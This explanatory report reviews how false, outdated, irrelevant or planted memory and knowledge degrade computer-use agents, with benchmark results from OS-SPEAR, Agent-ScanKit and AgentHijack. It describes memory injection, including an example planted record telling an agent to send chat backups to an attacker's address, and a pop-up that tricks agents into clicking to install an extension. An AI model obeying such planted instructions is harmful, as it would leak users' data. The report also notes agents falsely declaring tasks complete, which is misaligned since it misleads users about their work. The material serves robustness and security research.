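# How wrong or irrelevant memory and knowledge affect computer-use agents

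## How computer-use agents receive memory and knowledge

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a desktop, phone or website by reading the screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. Researchers also call these systems GUI agents, after the graphical user interface, or OS agents, after the operating system. A user might ask one to fill in an expense form or change a setting, and the agent works through the ordinary menus and buttons until it judges the task finished.

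Developers give many agents supplied context, meaning anything besides the user's instruction and the current screen. This includes memory, which is a record of the agent's own earlier steps, tasks or conversations, and knowledge, which is guidance on operating the software from some other source, such as a step list or a tutorial. Good context can save an agent from rediscovering where a menu is. But if the context is false or belongs to a different task, an agent that trusts it may do worse than one given only the instruction and the screen.

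### One step of an agent

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents*, divide an agent into perception, which gathers information from the screen, system logs and the user; a "brain", which interprets that information and plans; and an action component, which operates the software. The brain is usually a multimodal model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Wu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OS-SPEAR*, a toolkit for testing such agents, write a single step as

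a_t = F(P, i, s_t, h_t)

At each step t, the agent F takes four inputs and outputs one action, a_t. The inputs are the system prompt P, the standing text in which a developer tells the model what its job is and how to phrase its actions; the user's instruction i; the current screenshot s_t; and the history h_t of what has happened so far in this attempt. The agent can click at a pair of coordinates, type text, scroll, open an app, go back, or wait. It can also end the attempt by declaring the task complete or impossible. To click, the model must also find the exact place on the screen where the intended action belongs, a skill known as grounding.

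The history starts empty and grows by one screenshot and one action at each step:

h_{t+1} = h_t ∪ {(s_t, a_t)}

The software responds to the action, the agent receives a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. The sequence of screens and actions is called a trajectory.

No symbol in the formula stands for stored memory or outside knowledge, and h_t records the current attempt. A developer can add a tutorial or a note from last week's task by appending it to P, placing it after the instruction in i, or inserting it into h_t. Wu and colleagues accordingly model textual disturbances as a function that turns (P, i, h_t) into an altered (P′, i′, h′_t). A separate function alters s_t to model image perturbations, which are changes to the screenshot such as noise, masking or cropping. In both cases, the agent computes its next action from the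 altered inputs. Developers can label a passage as retrieved advice, but the label is more text for the model to interpret, and the formula doesn't force the model to give the user's words more weight than a stored note.

### How memory forms and comes back

*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in multimodal agents, separates memory from context. Context is the information in the model's current input. Memory is the mechanism that determines what is kept from earlier experience and when it re-enters the context. It works as a cycle in which the system forms a record, stores it, perhaps revises it, and retrieves it for a later task, when the model may or may not use it.

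What an agent records when it writes a memory limits what it can use later. A stored screenshot keeps the layout, colors and exact position of a button, but it takes more storage and processing. A written summary is compact and easy to search and edit, but it drops any detail that nobody expected to need. Some systems keep both and link the summary to the image.

Retrieval commonly works by similarity. A model converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists, and the system returns the records closest to the current request. This closeness measures subject matter, so a false account of how to change a setting, or an account of last year's version of the app, can match the request as closely as a true one. Much therefore depends on whether the system corrects or removes such records. In what Guo and colleagues call static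 memory, the stored content never changes after the system forms it, so outdated entries remain. Dynamic memory can revise or invalidate entries by a fixed policy, and self-evolving memory also changes the policy in response to feedback.

The survey also distinguishes several ways memory can fail when an agent needs it. The agent may not retrieve the relevant record, may retrieve it but apply it wrongly, or may answer correctly from what the model learned in training without using the record. The last case complicates tests of bad memory, because an agent that ignores its records will look robust to false ones even though it also gains nothing from true ones.

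Giving an agent knowledge takes fewer steps than giving it memory, because knowledge doesn't have to be distilled from the agent's own experience. A step list lists the required clicks in order. A tutorial, usually written for people, explains a feature at more length and often covers related tasks, so even the right tutorial can contain a lot of text the agent doesn't need. With web search, the system looks for guidance when it receives the task, and the quality of the help depends on the query and the pages it returns.

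An early system that combined stored experience with web search is Agent S, which Agashe, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Agent S*, built for desktop work. A module called the Manager looks at the user's task T and the opening screen O and writes a query Q in the form "How to do X". The query goes to a web search engine and also to a store called narrative memory, which holds summaries of whole past tasks, failures included, without the specific actions. A language model then merges the two results. In slightly simplified notation:

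Q = LLM(T, O)

K_web = Retrieve(Web, Q), E = Retrieve(narrative memory, Q)

K_fused = LLM(E, K_web)

The Manager uses this single guideline to plan an ordered queue of subtasks. For each subtask, a Worker searches a second store, episodic memory, for a detailed plan from a similar subtask that an earlier Worker marked as done. These plans include concrete actions.

Agent S fills both stores by itself. When a Worker signals that it has finished, a Self-Evaluator module summarizes the strategy and saves it. The module also judges whether whole tasks succeeded, without human feedback or an answer key. A Worker that wrongly signals that it has finished can therefore cause a faulty plan to be saved as a success and reused by later Workers. Agashe and colleagues created the starting contents by having the agent practice on generated tasks using only web knowledge and saving the results, so a mistake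 on a web page can also enter memory. The merging step can make such mistakes harder to trace, because the merged guideline need not record which of its sentences came from the web and which from experience.

Agent S still raised the success rate from the baseline's 11.21% to 20.58% on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, and from 13.3% to 18.2% on a comparable Windows benchmark. Those gains come from the whole design, which also changed how the agent perceived and selected items on the screen.

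### Four kinds of faulty context

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to turn off a messaging app's read receipts, which show a sender when the recipient opened a message. In the installed version, the switch is under Settings, then Privacy.

Incorrect context is relevant to the task but false. For example, if the task is to turn off read receipts, a step list might direct the agent to Settings, then Chats, where there is no such switch. Or a memory record might state that the agent turned receipts off yesterday, when it never did. The agent can discover that the directions are wrong when it opens Chats and sees no switch, and then look elsewhere. The false record is harder to catch because the agent may declare the task complete without opening any screen that would show that receipts are still on.

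Irrelevant context may be entirely true. For example, the agent might receive steps for muting a group chat in the same app, or a note that the user prefers window seats. Nothing on the screen contradicts either, so the agent has to work out from the instruction that they do not apply. The muting steps seem more likely to mislead the agent because they begin on the same screens as the task, and a similarity search is more likely to return them.

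Outdated context was correct until the software changed. For example, an agent might have turned receipts off in the spring through Settings, then Account, before the app's developer moved the switch in the summer. The agent's record accurately describes what worked in the spring, but it now points to the wrong place. The record's date or the app's version number might give the agent reason to doubt it, if the system stored either.

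Planted context is a record that an attacker wrote or altered. It could read like ordinary advice from an earlier run, such as advice to send a backup of the chats to a certain address before changing a privacy setting. Chen and colleagues classify this as memory injection, in which malicious records enter an agent's memory and the agent retrieves them during a later task. They list stored task plans, past interactions and retrieved documents among the targets of memory attacks, so these attacks can affect knowledge as well as memory in the narrower sense.

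These kinds overlap. Outdated directions are false today, and an attacker can plant a wrong path as easily as a harmful instruction. The remedy still depends partly on where the bad record came from, because a date stamp can expose an old record but does not protect against an attacker who can write a fresh date.

### Measuring the damage

Experiments on faulty context measure an agent's success by step or by task. The step success rate is the share of steps at which the agent's action matches the correct one, and the task success rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly. Studies of attacks also report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

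An agent can fail at its task even when attacks on it rarely succeed. Wu and colleagues classify each action under attack as correct, intended by the adversary, or neither. In their tests with adversarial content, the phone agent AgentCPM-GUI-8B took the adversary's action 3.98% of the time and the correct one 59.16% of the time. An attack can also succeed even when the agent completes its task. In the read-receipts example, an agent could send the chats to the attacker and then turn the receipts off.

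Agents complete whole tasks less often than they get single steps right, mostly because a task requires many correct steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. A ten-step task therefore succeeds about 60% of the time when p is 0.95 and about 35% of the time when p is 0.90. On these assumptions, a memory record that lowered the agent's accuracy per step from 95% to 90% would lower its success rate on ten-step tasks by about 25 percentage points.

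Steps in real tasks are not independent, and results from *OS-SPEAR* show roughly how far off the compounding formula is. On 696 recorded tasks averaging 9.54 steps, AgentCPM-GUI-8B got 84.14% of steps right and completed 25.72% of tasks, compared with about 19% under the formula. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B got 62.97% of steps right and completed 11.32% of tasks, compared with roughly 1% under the formula. Errors evidently cluster, leaving some tasks free of them, and differences in task length also widen the gap. It also matters which steps fail. Qwen3-VL-4B's step accuracy was about ten points lower than OS-Atlas-Pro-7B's, but it completed slightly more tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute such reversals to failures at critical steps, such as announcing completion too early. The formula can therefore warn of the direction and rough size of the effect, but it cannot convert a measured loss per step into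 a loss per task.

### What agents could do by late 2026

Agent S's score of 20.58% is now out of date. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark team's official results, listed the best system at 90.2% in August 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. For phones, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld, a standard test, as nearly saturated for specialized agents on simpler single-app tasks.

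Longer tasks are still harder for agents. Tasks in the original OSWorld take agents fewer than 30 steps on average, whereas those in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take more than 250. Over 250 steps, an agent that got 99% of steps right, with independent errors and no way to repair them, would finish about 8% of tasks. Current agents do much better than that, though their scores depend heavily on whether graders give credit for unfinished work. Steel.dev, which runs a public leaderboard, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only complete success counts, in a run that used modified tasks and grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a partial-credit score of 72.6% on the tasks that need no internet connection, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Ellis's *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that OS-Omni, a late November 2026 benchmark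 covering six platforms, still showed significant gaps between agents and people on long tasks.

Computer use is now an ordinary product feature, and some deployed systems also have memory. Google built computer use into its Gemini 3.5 Flash model for desktops, browsers and phones, as The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reported in June 2026. In OpenAI's Codex, which can operate a computer as well as write code, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that outlast its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Earlier versions compressed a long session into a summary each time the window filled, and each compression could lose details such as why a fix had failed. The older windows now stay searchable alongside the notes, so the agent can check a doubtful note against the original messages and tool outputs. OpenAI introduced the feature in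 September 2026 as an experimental option that would soon become the default, and described it mainly in terms of long programming sessions.

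## Text and image disturbances compared on 22 agents (OS-SPEAR)

Tests of computer-use agents usually disturb either the screenshot or the text, so they can't show which does more harm. *OS-SPEAR* (Wu and colleagues, April 2026) applied both kinds of disturbance to the same 1,000 phone screenshots and ran 22 agents on every version. The agents were models trained to operate software, nearly all with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues excluded models such as GPT-5 because they did not consider them designed for this work, so the results do not cover the closed systems near the top of current leaderboards.

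The screenshots come from AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks described in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024). Twenty annotators carried out everyday tasks on real Android phones, producing 15,283 demonstrations that covered 833 apps and averaged 5.5 steps. Before each action, the annotator typed a short description of it, as if telling someone else what to do. Each task therefore has an overall instruction, such as setting an alarm for Saturday at 6 a.m., and a list of step instructions, such as adding a new alarm and then setting the hours to 6.

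Each agent in this test receives one screenshot and must produce the correct next action, so all the scores are step success rates. Li and colleagues point out that such offline scoring gives no credit for a different valid route or for correcting a mistake. In a full task, an agent that follows bad advice into the wrong menu might back out and finish, but here the first wrong tap counts as a failure and the agent never sees the menu it opened. All errors also count the same, although an agent can undo a stray tap but not a premature declaration that the task is complete. *RealGUINoise* (2026) reports relative losses from visual noise of 6.6% to 62.5%, depending on the agent, in running tasks, where agents can recover or make things worse.

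### The ten disturbances

Five of the disturbances change the screenshot but keep the target, the place where the correct action belongs, in the picture. Masking blacks out other parts of the layout at random, which may include a heading that shows which menu the agent is in. Zooming in crops the screen to a smaller area. Gaussian noise adds random values to the pixels, like heavy grain in a photograph, at three strengths that Wu and colleagues label 30%, 50% and 70%.

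The other five disturbances add text, which would look roughly like this for the task of turning off read receipts. For state conflict, Wu and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write a phrase stating that the task was already complete, such as "read receipts are now off". Bad memory is the agent's own action history in random order. Bad knowledge is a scrambled list of step instructions, such as "tap the read-receipts switch, open the app, tap Privacy, open Settings". Irrelevant memory consists of statements about things like identity or mood that have nothing to do with operating a phone. Irrelevant knowledge is a list of step instructions for another task, such as setting an alarm.

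The labels are a little misleading. Only the completion message is incorrect context in the sense that it makes a false statement about the task. The "bad" memory and knowledge contain accurate entries in the wrong order. No disturbance directs the agent to a plausible but wrong place, such as Settings and then Chats, and none uses outdated records or text from an attacker. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) comes closer to such cases by injecting realistic errors into the records it uses to train agents.

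### Average results

Wu and colleagues publish every agent's score under every condition but no averages across agents. The averages in this table were calculated for this report and give all 22 agents equal weight. The changes were calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Condition | Mean step success | Change in points | Agents that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 58.7% | | |
| Masking | 52.0% | −6.7 | 22 |
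| Zooming in | 54.6% | −4.2 | 20 |
| Noise, 30% | 57.2% | −1.5 | 19 |
| Noise, 50% | 56.4% | −2.3 | 21 |
| Noise, 70% | 55.6% | −3.2 | 19 |
| False completion message | 54.5% | −4.2 | 16 |
| Bad memory (shuffled history) | 61.8% | +3.1 | 2 |
| Bad knowledge (scrambled steps) | 63.8% | +5.1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant memory | 57.9% | −0.8 | 12 |
| Irrelevant knowledge | 47.7% | −11.0 | 22 |

The image results support one of the paper's main findings, that agents depend heavily on seeing the whole screen. Masking and cropping reduce performance more than the strongest noise does, even though they leave the target intact and noise degrades it. An agent evidently uses the rest of the screen to work out where it is.

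Small differences in single scores deserve some caution. With n screenshots and a success rate p, the standard error of one agent's score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.587 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. A comparison between two conditions is usually more precise, because the agent sees the same screenshots in both. If D is the share of screenshots on which its result changes in either direction, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(D / n), or 1 point when a tenth of the results change and 1.4 points when a fifth do. Only the totals are public, so D is unknown. GLM-4.5V's scores give some idea of the random variation. Its score fell by 3.6 points at the weakest level of noise but was 58.0% at both stronger levels, exactly the same as without noise.

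All 22 agents saw the same 1,000 screenshots, so an unusual sample would shift their scores together. Averaging over the agents therefore removes less sampling error than it would if each had seen different screenshots. Sampling error could explain a mean change of 0.8 points, but a change of 11 points is far too large.

### Lists of steps for another task

Irrelevant knowledge did the most damage of the ten disturbances and lowered every agent's score, though by very different amounts. Without disturbance, Qwen3-VL-8B and GELab-Zero-4B both got 62.8% of steps right. With the unrelated list, Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 35.3% and GELab-Zero-4B only to 60.3%. The smaller loss is a net change of 25 screenshots, which is statistically significant at the 95% level only if fewer than about 160 results changed in either direction. UI-TARS-72B-SFT, one of the largest agents tested, fell from 56.9% to 46.0%,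 almost exactly the average loss.

Larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. In the Qwen3-VL family, the model with 2 billion parameters lost 10.4 points, the 4-billion model 6.9, the 8-billion model 27.5 and the 32-billion model 16.9. In the older Qwen2.5-VL family, the smallest model lost 13.9 points and the three larger ones lost between 4.2 and 6.1. Qwen3-VL-8B is probably so easy to mislead because of how its developers trained it, since both smaller and larger models in its family lost less.

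When the user wants read receipts turned off, an agent probably acts on steps for setting an alarm partly because they are written as short commands, the same style as the step instructions that many phone agents learn to carry out. Nothing in a command to tap a button marks it as belonging to another task. The available actions may add to the problem, because the agents can open any app by name from any screen. If an unrelated list begins by opening the Clock app, the agent can carry out that step at once.

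The published scores cannot confirm this, because they don't separate steps where an agent followed the unrelated list from steps where it made some other mistake. That breakdown would help developers choose a fix. Agents that follow the list need training to check advice against the user's request, but a shorter prompt might be enough if the extra text is only a distraction.

### Why scrambled steps helped

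Compared with no added text, scrambled step lists raised the scores of 21 of the 22 agents, and shuffled histories raised the scores of 20. GUI-owl-32B gained 10.6 points from the scrambled list and 9.0 from the shuffled history. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents are insensitive to temporal causality in text, meaning that they can extract the key information without relying on its order.

A simpler explanation is that the text reveals the answer. Suppose the agent has the four steps for read receipts in scrambled order and is looking at the messaging app's Settings menu. The app and Settings are already open, and the read-receipts switch isn't visible. The only step it can take now is tapping Privacy, and the screen has a button with that name. The agent can choose it without understanding the sequence, because the screenshot shows which step comes next.

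Many screens had little history to shuffle. An attempt has no earlier actions at its first screen and only one at its second, so shuffling cannot change the history at either. Since AndroidControl tasks average 5.5 steps, these two positions could make up as much as 36% of a random sample of screens. At the third screen the history has two entries, and a random shuffle leaves them in the correct order half the time.

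The explanation works only if the undisturbed agents lacked the same information, and Wu and colleagues say only that this condition had no perturbation. For the step list, another experiment gives fairly strong evidence that they did lack it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-ScanKit*, ran eight of the same agents on AndroidControl, once with only the overall instruction and once with the correct instruction for the current step. They averaged 62.7% with the overall instruction and 82.2% with the step instruction (calculated here, as are the two averages that follow). In OS-SPEAR, the eight averaged 57.2% undisturbed, and each scored 7 to 42 points lower than it had with the step instruction. The two experiments used different samples and possibly different prompts, but gaps that wide would be hard to explain if the undisturbed agents already had a list containing the answer.

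In OS-SPEAR, the same eight agents averaged 62.5% with the scrambled list, about 5 points above their undisturbed scores. The single correct instruction raised their scores by about 20 points. Li and colleagues had found a similar benefit from step instructions in models that read a text description of the screen instead of the image. Their best fine-tuned model rose from 71.5% to 86.6%, and GPT-4, which they did not fine-tune, rose from 32.1% to 51.7%. A scrambled list therefore seems to give agents roughly a quarter of the gain they get from the correct instruction alone, and the rest may be lost because they pick the wrong entry.

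OS-SPEAR does not test agents with the list in its proper order, so its data can't show whether they are indifferent to order. An indifferent agent would do as well with a scrambled list as with an ordered one. The scrambled list added 5 points. If the ordered list also added 5, the claim of indifference would be right, but if it added 15, scrambling would have removed most of the list's benefit.

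It is less clear whether the undisturbed agents received their own history. Wu and colleagues' formula for an ordinary step includes the history as an input, which suggests that the agents already had an ordered record. But then adding a shuffled copy should not have helped, and 20 agents improved. The gains make more sense if the undisturbed agents received each screenshot without any history, because even a shuffled record would then have added information. An experiment comparing an ordered history, a shuffled history and no history would resolve this.

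A bare list of past actions may also matter little in any order. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiconAgent*, gave a model histories of zero, one or two earlier steps and had it attempt each step eight times with each history length. The best length varied from step to step, and sometimes the shorter history did considerably better. In a separate analysis of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which they had trained to use history, past actions brought limited benefit without the matching screenshots. The standard version of that model gained only 1.1 points from the shuffled history in OS-SPEAR. If agents get little from their past actions, shuffling those actions will look harmless no matter how well the agents understand sequence.

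### Irrelevant memory and false completion

With irrelevant memory, twelve agents scored lower, nine scored higher and one stayed the same. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B fell by 8.8 points, half of the total net loss, and the mean loss across the other 21 agents was 0.4 points. Wu and colleagues write that irrelevant memory, irrelevant knowledge and state conflict all significantly degrade performance across most models, but their scores don't support this for irrelevant memory.

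The two kinds of irrelevant text had very different effects, so irrelevance alone can't explain the harm. A list of steps, unlike a remark about somebody's mood, contains things to click, and an agent has to notice that the steps serve a different goal before it can ignore them. The two texts presumably also differed in length and layout, but the comparison does suggest that an irrelevant record of the user's preferences is less dangerous to an agent than an irrelevant set of directions. This may not hold for memories from closely related tasks, since the irrelevant memories in this test were completely unrelated to using a phone.

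The false completion message lowered the mean by 4.2 points, and a few agents account for most of that drop. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 27.9 points, Qwen3-VL-32B lost 20.1 and GLM-4.5V lost 11.2. Excluding the two Qwen models, the mean loss was 2.2 points. Six agents did better with the message, including MAI-UI-8B, which gained 4.5 points, and UI-TARS-72B-SFT, which gained 4.0.

Those gains may come from the last screen of a task, where the message is true and the correct action is to declare completion. In the AndroidControl test data that Cheng and colleagues used, 1,543 of 9,987 screens (about 15%) call for that action. If the OS-SPEAR sample has a similar mix, the "false" message would have been accurate on about 150 of the 1,000 screenshots and helped agents there, partly hiding the harm it did on the others. A score for unfinished screens alone would better measure how easily an agent stops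 too early.

### Weighing text against images

The most harmful disturbance was textual, an unrelated list of steps that lowered scores by 11.0 points on average. Masking, the worst image disturbance, lowered them by 6.7. As a group, however, the five image disturbances were more harmful, with a mean loss of 3.6 points compared with 1.6 for the five textual ones (both means calculated for this report).

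But the textual average includes the two conditions that raised scores. The other three lowered scores by 5.3 points on average. Three of the five image conditions are noise at different strengths. Counting noise once, at its average effect, raises the image loss to 4.4 points. On these averages, text disturbances are somewhat more harmful than image disturbances, so the ranking depends on how the conditions are averaged.

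A deeper problem is that the text and image disturbances are not matched in strength. No common scale relates 70% noise to one unrelated step list, and a harsher image disturbance could reverse the result. The effect of cropping, for example, depends heavily on how the crop is made. Cheng and colleagues divided each screen into quarters and enlarged the quarter that contained the target. Eleven agents then failed on between 36.5% and 98.8% of the steps they had previously got right. The crop in OS-SPEAR lowered the mean score by only 4.2 points. GUI-owl-7B scored slightly higher with the OS-SPEAR crop, but failed on 38.9% of its previously correct steps with the crop Cheng and colleagues used. One way researchers could match disturbances is to test people on the same altered inputs, because an unrelated list would hardly slow most people down and a badly cropped screen might.

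The scrambled lists also distort the rankings that Wu and colleagues derive from these scores. The rankings use each agent's average relative loss, so an agent moves up if a disturbance helps it. MAI-UI-8B ranks first for robustness to text because its average over the five textual conditions was 2.4 points higher than its undisturbed score, even though it lost 6.1 points with the unrelated step list. Qwen3-VL-2B got only 42.0% of undisturbed steps right, but it ranks second of 22 for overall robustness, helped by a gain of 14.2 points from the scrambled list. UI-Venus-1.5-8B ranks tenth, although it scored higher than Qwen3-VL-2B under all ten disturbances.

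Robustness does differ between text and images for some agents, as OS-SPEAR concludes. Its example of an agent that handles text well and images badly is UI-TARS-72B-SFT, which ranks third for text and nineteenth for images. The agent did handle images badly, losing 12.0 points to masking. But its high rank for text is due in large part to gains of 8.2 points from the shuffled history and 6.4 from the scrambled steps, and the unrelated list hurt it about as much as it hurt the average agent. GLM-4.5V, the paper's example of an agent that handles images well and text badly, is more convincing. It lost 0.8 points to masking and 1.4 to cropping, compared with 11.2 to the completion message and 9.1 to the unrelated list.

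### Hiding the target and replacing the instruction (Agent-ScanKit)

Cheng and colleagues also disturbed text and images, but to find out how far agents reason about a task and how far they rely on "memory", meaning patterns absorbed in training, such as expecting a confirm button at the bottom right, and not stored records of earlier work. In most tests, they gave each agent only steps it had already got right with the correct step instruction, and reported the share it failed after the disturbance. A disturbance cannot raise a score under this design, and the losses look much larger than in OS-SPEAR, where an agent can also succeed on steps it had previously missed.

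Their masking is nearly the opposite of OS-SPEAR's. They covered only the target, using a 50-pixel black block. A careful agent should notice that the button is gone, so a small drop in success is the worrying result. Aguvis-7B failed on only 13.3% of its steps and placed 99.5% of its clicks within 50 pixels of where it had clicked before the masking. When they filled the area in from the surrounding pixels instead, leaving no black block to notice, it failed on 1.8%. AgentCPM-GUI-8B reacted more. It failed on 49.8% of masked steps, and on 18.2% it chose to go back, wait or declare the task finished.

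An agent that clicks on a hidden button may have learned the layout, but it may also have worked out the position from the instruction and neighboring buttons, or seen part of a larger button that the 50-pixel block did not cover. The scoring also accepts clicks some distance from the target. A further test of UI-TARS-7B-SFT gives better evidence of learned layouts. With neither a screenshot nor a step instruction, the model still chose the right action in the right place 15.1% of the time, which it could hardly have done without habits from training. Such habits also limit how much the screen can protect an agent from false directions. A wrong path in a step list does less harm if the agent notices that an expected button is missing, but several of these agents often did not notice.

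For the text tests, Cheng and colleagues used steps that involved typing or opening an app. Removing the first word of the correct step instruction caused nine agents to fail on 5.2% to 57.7% of these steps. Most agents still chose the right type of action but got the text or the app wrong. When the researchers instead replaced the whole instruction with an order to click the Amazon app, failure rates ranged from 6.6% for Aguvis-7B to 97.7% for GUI-Owl-7B.

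They treat a high failure rate after this replacement as a sign that the agent follows instructions, and a low one as a sign that it relies on the screen. OS-SPEAR would count the same failures as a weakness. Both views are defensible, because the false order appeared where the agent normally finds the command for the current step, and a developer would usually want the agent to obey that command. The agent has much less reason to obey an unrelated list supplied as extra knowledge.

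Five agents were tested in both experiments. The table's OS-SPEAR column gives each agent's net loss from the unrelated list as a share of its undisturbed score (calculated for this report), which is closer to Agent-ScanKit's scale.

| Agent | Loss from an unrelated step list, Wu and colleagues | Failures after a replaced instruction, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 34% | 20.1% |
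| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 28% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 8% | 76.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 7% | 97.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 7% | 76.1% |

The five agents rank in almost exactly the opposite order on the two tests. The three that failed on about three quarters or more of the steps with the false instruction lost little when the unrelated list appeared as additional text. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B failed least often with the false instruction but lost the most to the list. Five agents are too few to establish a rule, and the experiments covered different kinds of steps. One possible interpretation is that agents that strongly tend to follow the designated instruction are also better at ignoring text outside it. If so, where a developer inserts retrieved knowledge could matter as much as what it contains, and a score on one of these tests would predict the score on the other poorly.

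The results on ending a task fit the same interpretation. When Cheng and colleagues gave UI-TARS-7B-SFT only the step instruction, it declared completion on 98.5% of the steps where that was correct, so text alone can make this agent stop. The completion message in OS-SPEAR barely changed the agent's score, which was 55.6% with the message and 55.4% undisturbed.

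## Screen disturbances in running tasks (AgentHijack and RealGUINoise)

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested phone agents in running apps instead of on recorded screenshots, and interrupted them as they worked. If a map app asked for the phone's location, accepting took the agent to the settings, and declining closed the app. Task success fell by as much as 33% for two agents, UI-TARS-72B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B.

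In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) steered agents off course partway through desktop tasks and found that they rarely returned to the earlier state on their own. When a separate recovery procedure showed the model the screen it should return to, recovery success rose more than tenfold.

### Nine disturbances on the desktop

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks with nine kinds of disturbance. Five are visual. A pop-up covers up to a quarter of the screen, the screenshot shrinks to half its width and height, 50 red stars appear at random places, a subtitle runs across the bottom, or an unrelated app opens alongside the work. The other four change the computer's state, which the screenshot shows accurately. At the third step, either a stray click lands on a random button or all windows minimize. Before the task begins, the researchers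 either cut the internet connection or lock the screen.

The table shows how many percentage points each disturbance lowered task success for three versions of UI-TARS (a model trained for computer use) and for six general models on average. The losses and averages were calculated from the published scores.

| Disturbance | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Six general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
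| *Undisturbed success* | 16.2% | 22.4% | 24.2% | 6.2% |
| Visual: pop-up | −3.1 | −6.9 | −13.9 | −4.2 |
| Visual: lower resolution | −6.2 | −8.1 | −12.5 | −1.8 |
| Visual: marks | −2.8 | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Visual: subtitle | −0.6 | −3.1 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Visual: second app | −2.4 | −3.4 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| State: stray click | −2.2 | −7.9 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| State: minimized windows | −2.6 | −7.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 |
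| State: no network | −2.9 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| State: locked screen | −7.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 | −2.0 |

The general models were GLM-4.5V, Llama 3.2 90B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They completed between 4.0% and 11.0% of tasks undisturbed and, averaged over the nine disturbances, lost between 31% and 65% of that success. Their losses in points look small only because their undisturbed success was low. Pop-ups lowered success by 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 13.9 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but those drops were 83% and 58% of the models' undisturbed success. *CogArena* (2026), a test of multimodal agents on behavioral experiments, also uses proportional losses, because starting scores on some of its tasks are two to three times higher than on others.

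With 369 tasks, a success rate of 24% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so many of the losses below 4 points could be due to chance. Averaged over the three UI-TARS models, the success rate fell by 4.8 points with the visual disturbances and by 5.6 points with the changes of state. Without the locked screen, the average loss from changes of state is only 3.6 points, so neither group is clearly worse.

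The locked screen is an odd test because Sun and colleagues put the computer's password in the general models' prompt but not in the UI-TARS prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the password, lost only 0.3 points to the lock. The UI-TARS models probably lost so much because they had no way of knowing what to type.

Two of the visual results also need careful interpretation. The default pop-up tells the agent to click at certain coordinates to install an extension and continue, a design that Sun and colleagues took from research on attacking agents. The pop-up therefore blocks the view and gives a misleading instruction. For the resolution test, they shrank the screenshot but left the desktop at full size. An agent that reads a button's position correctly from the small image will still miss the button unless the software converts the coordinates to the desktop's scale, so some of the drop in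 performance may have nothing to do with how well the agent sees.

All these agents are weak by current standards, and they had few steps to recover. AgentHijack gives its step limit as 10 in one place and 15 in another, while the Claude Fable 5 run that Yutori lists had a limit of 100.

### Visual noise and page structure

*RealGUINoise* tests newer models on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 types of noise in four categories. Visual noise, such as a cookie banner or tiny text, changes how the interface looks or where things are. Temporal noise, such as a delay or an incoming call, changes when information becomes available. Behavioral noise changes how the interface responds, for example by making a page snap from section to section as the agent scrolls. Logical noise makes the content misleading, ambiguous or contradictory.

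Each agent attempted every task three times with noise and three times without, with at most ten steps per attempt. The main measure, Pass@3, is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in three attempts. The relative loss is

(p_clean − p_noisy) / p_clean

where both values of p are Pass@3 scores. This measure is forgiving. If an agent's chance of success on each attempt fell from 50% to 25%, and attempts were independent, Pass@3 would fall from 87.5% to 57.8%. The reported loss would be 34%, although the agent had become half as reliable.

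Visual noise did the least damage of the four categories, with a relative loss of 16.0%, compared with 23.1% for behavioral, 26.7% for logical and 35.3% for temporal noise. The averages hide large differences between agents under visual noise:

| Agent | What it receives | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Messages and tool output, no screenshot | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | 6.6% |
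| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognized text and icons | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Labeled screenshot, text of page elements | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot, page structure | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labeled screenshot, app structure | 62.5% |

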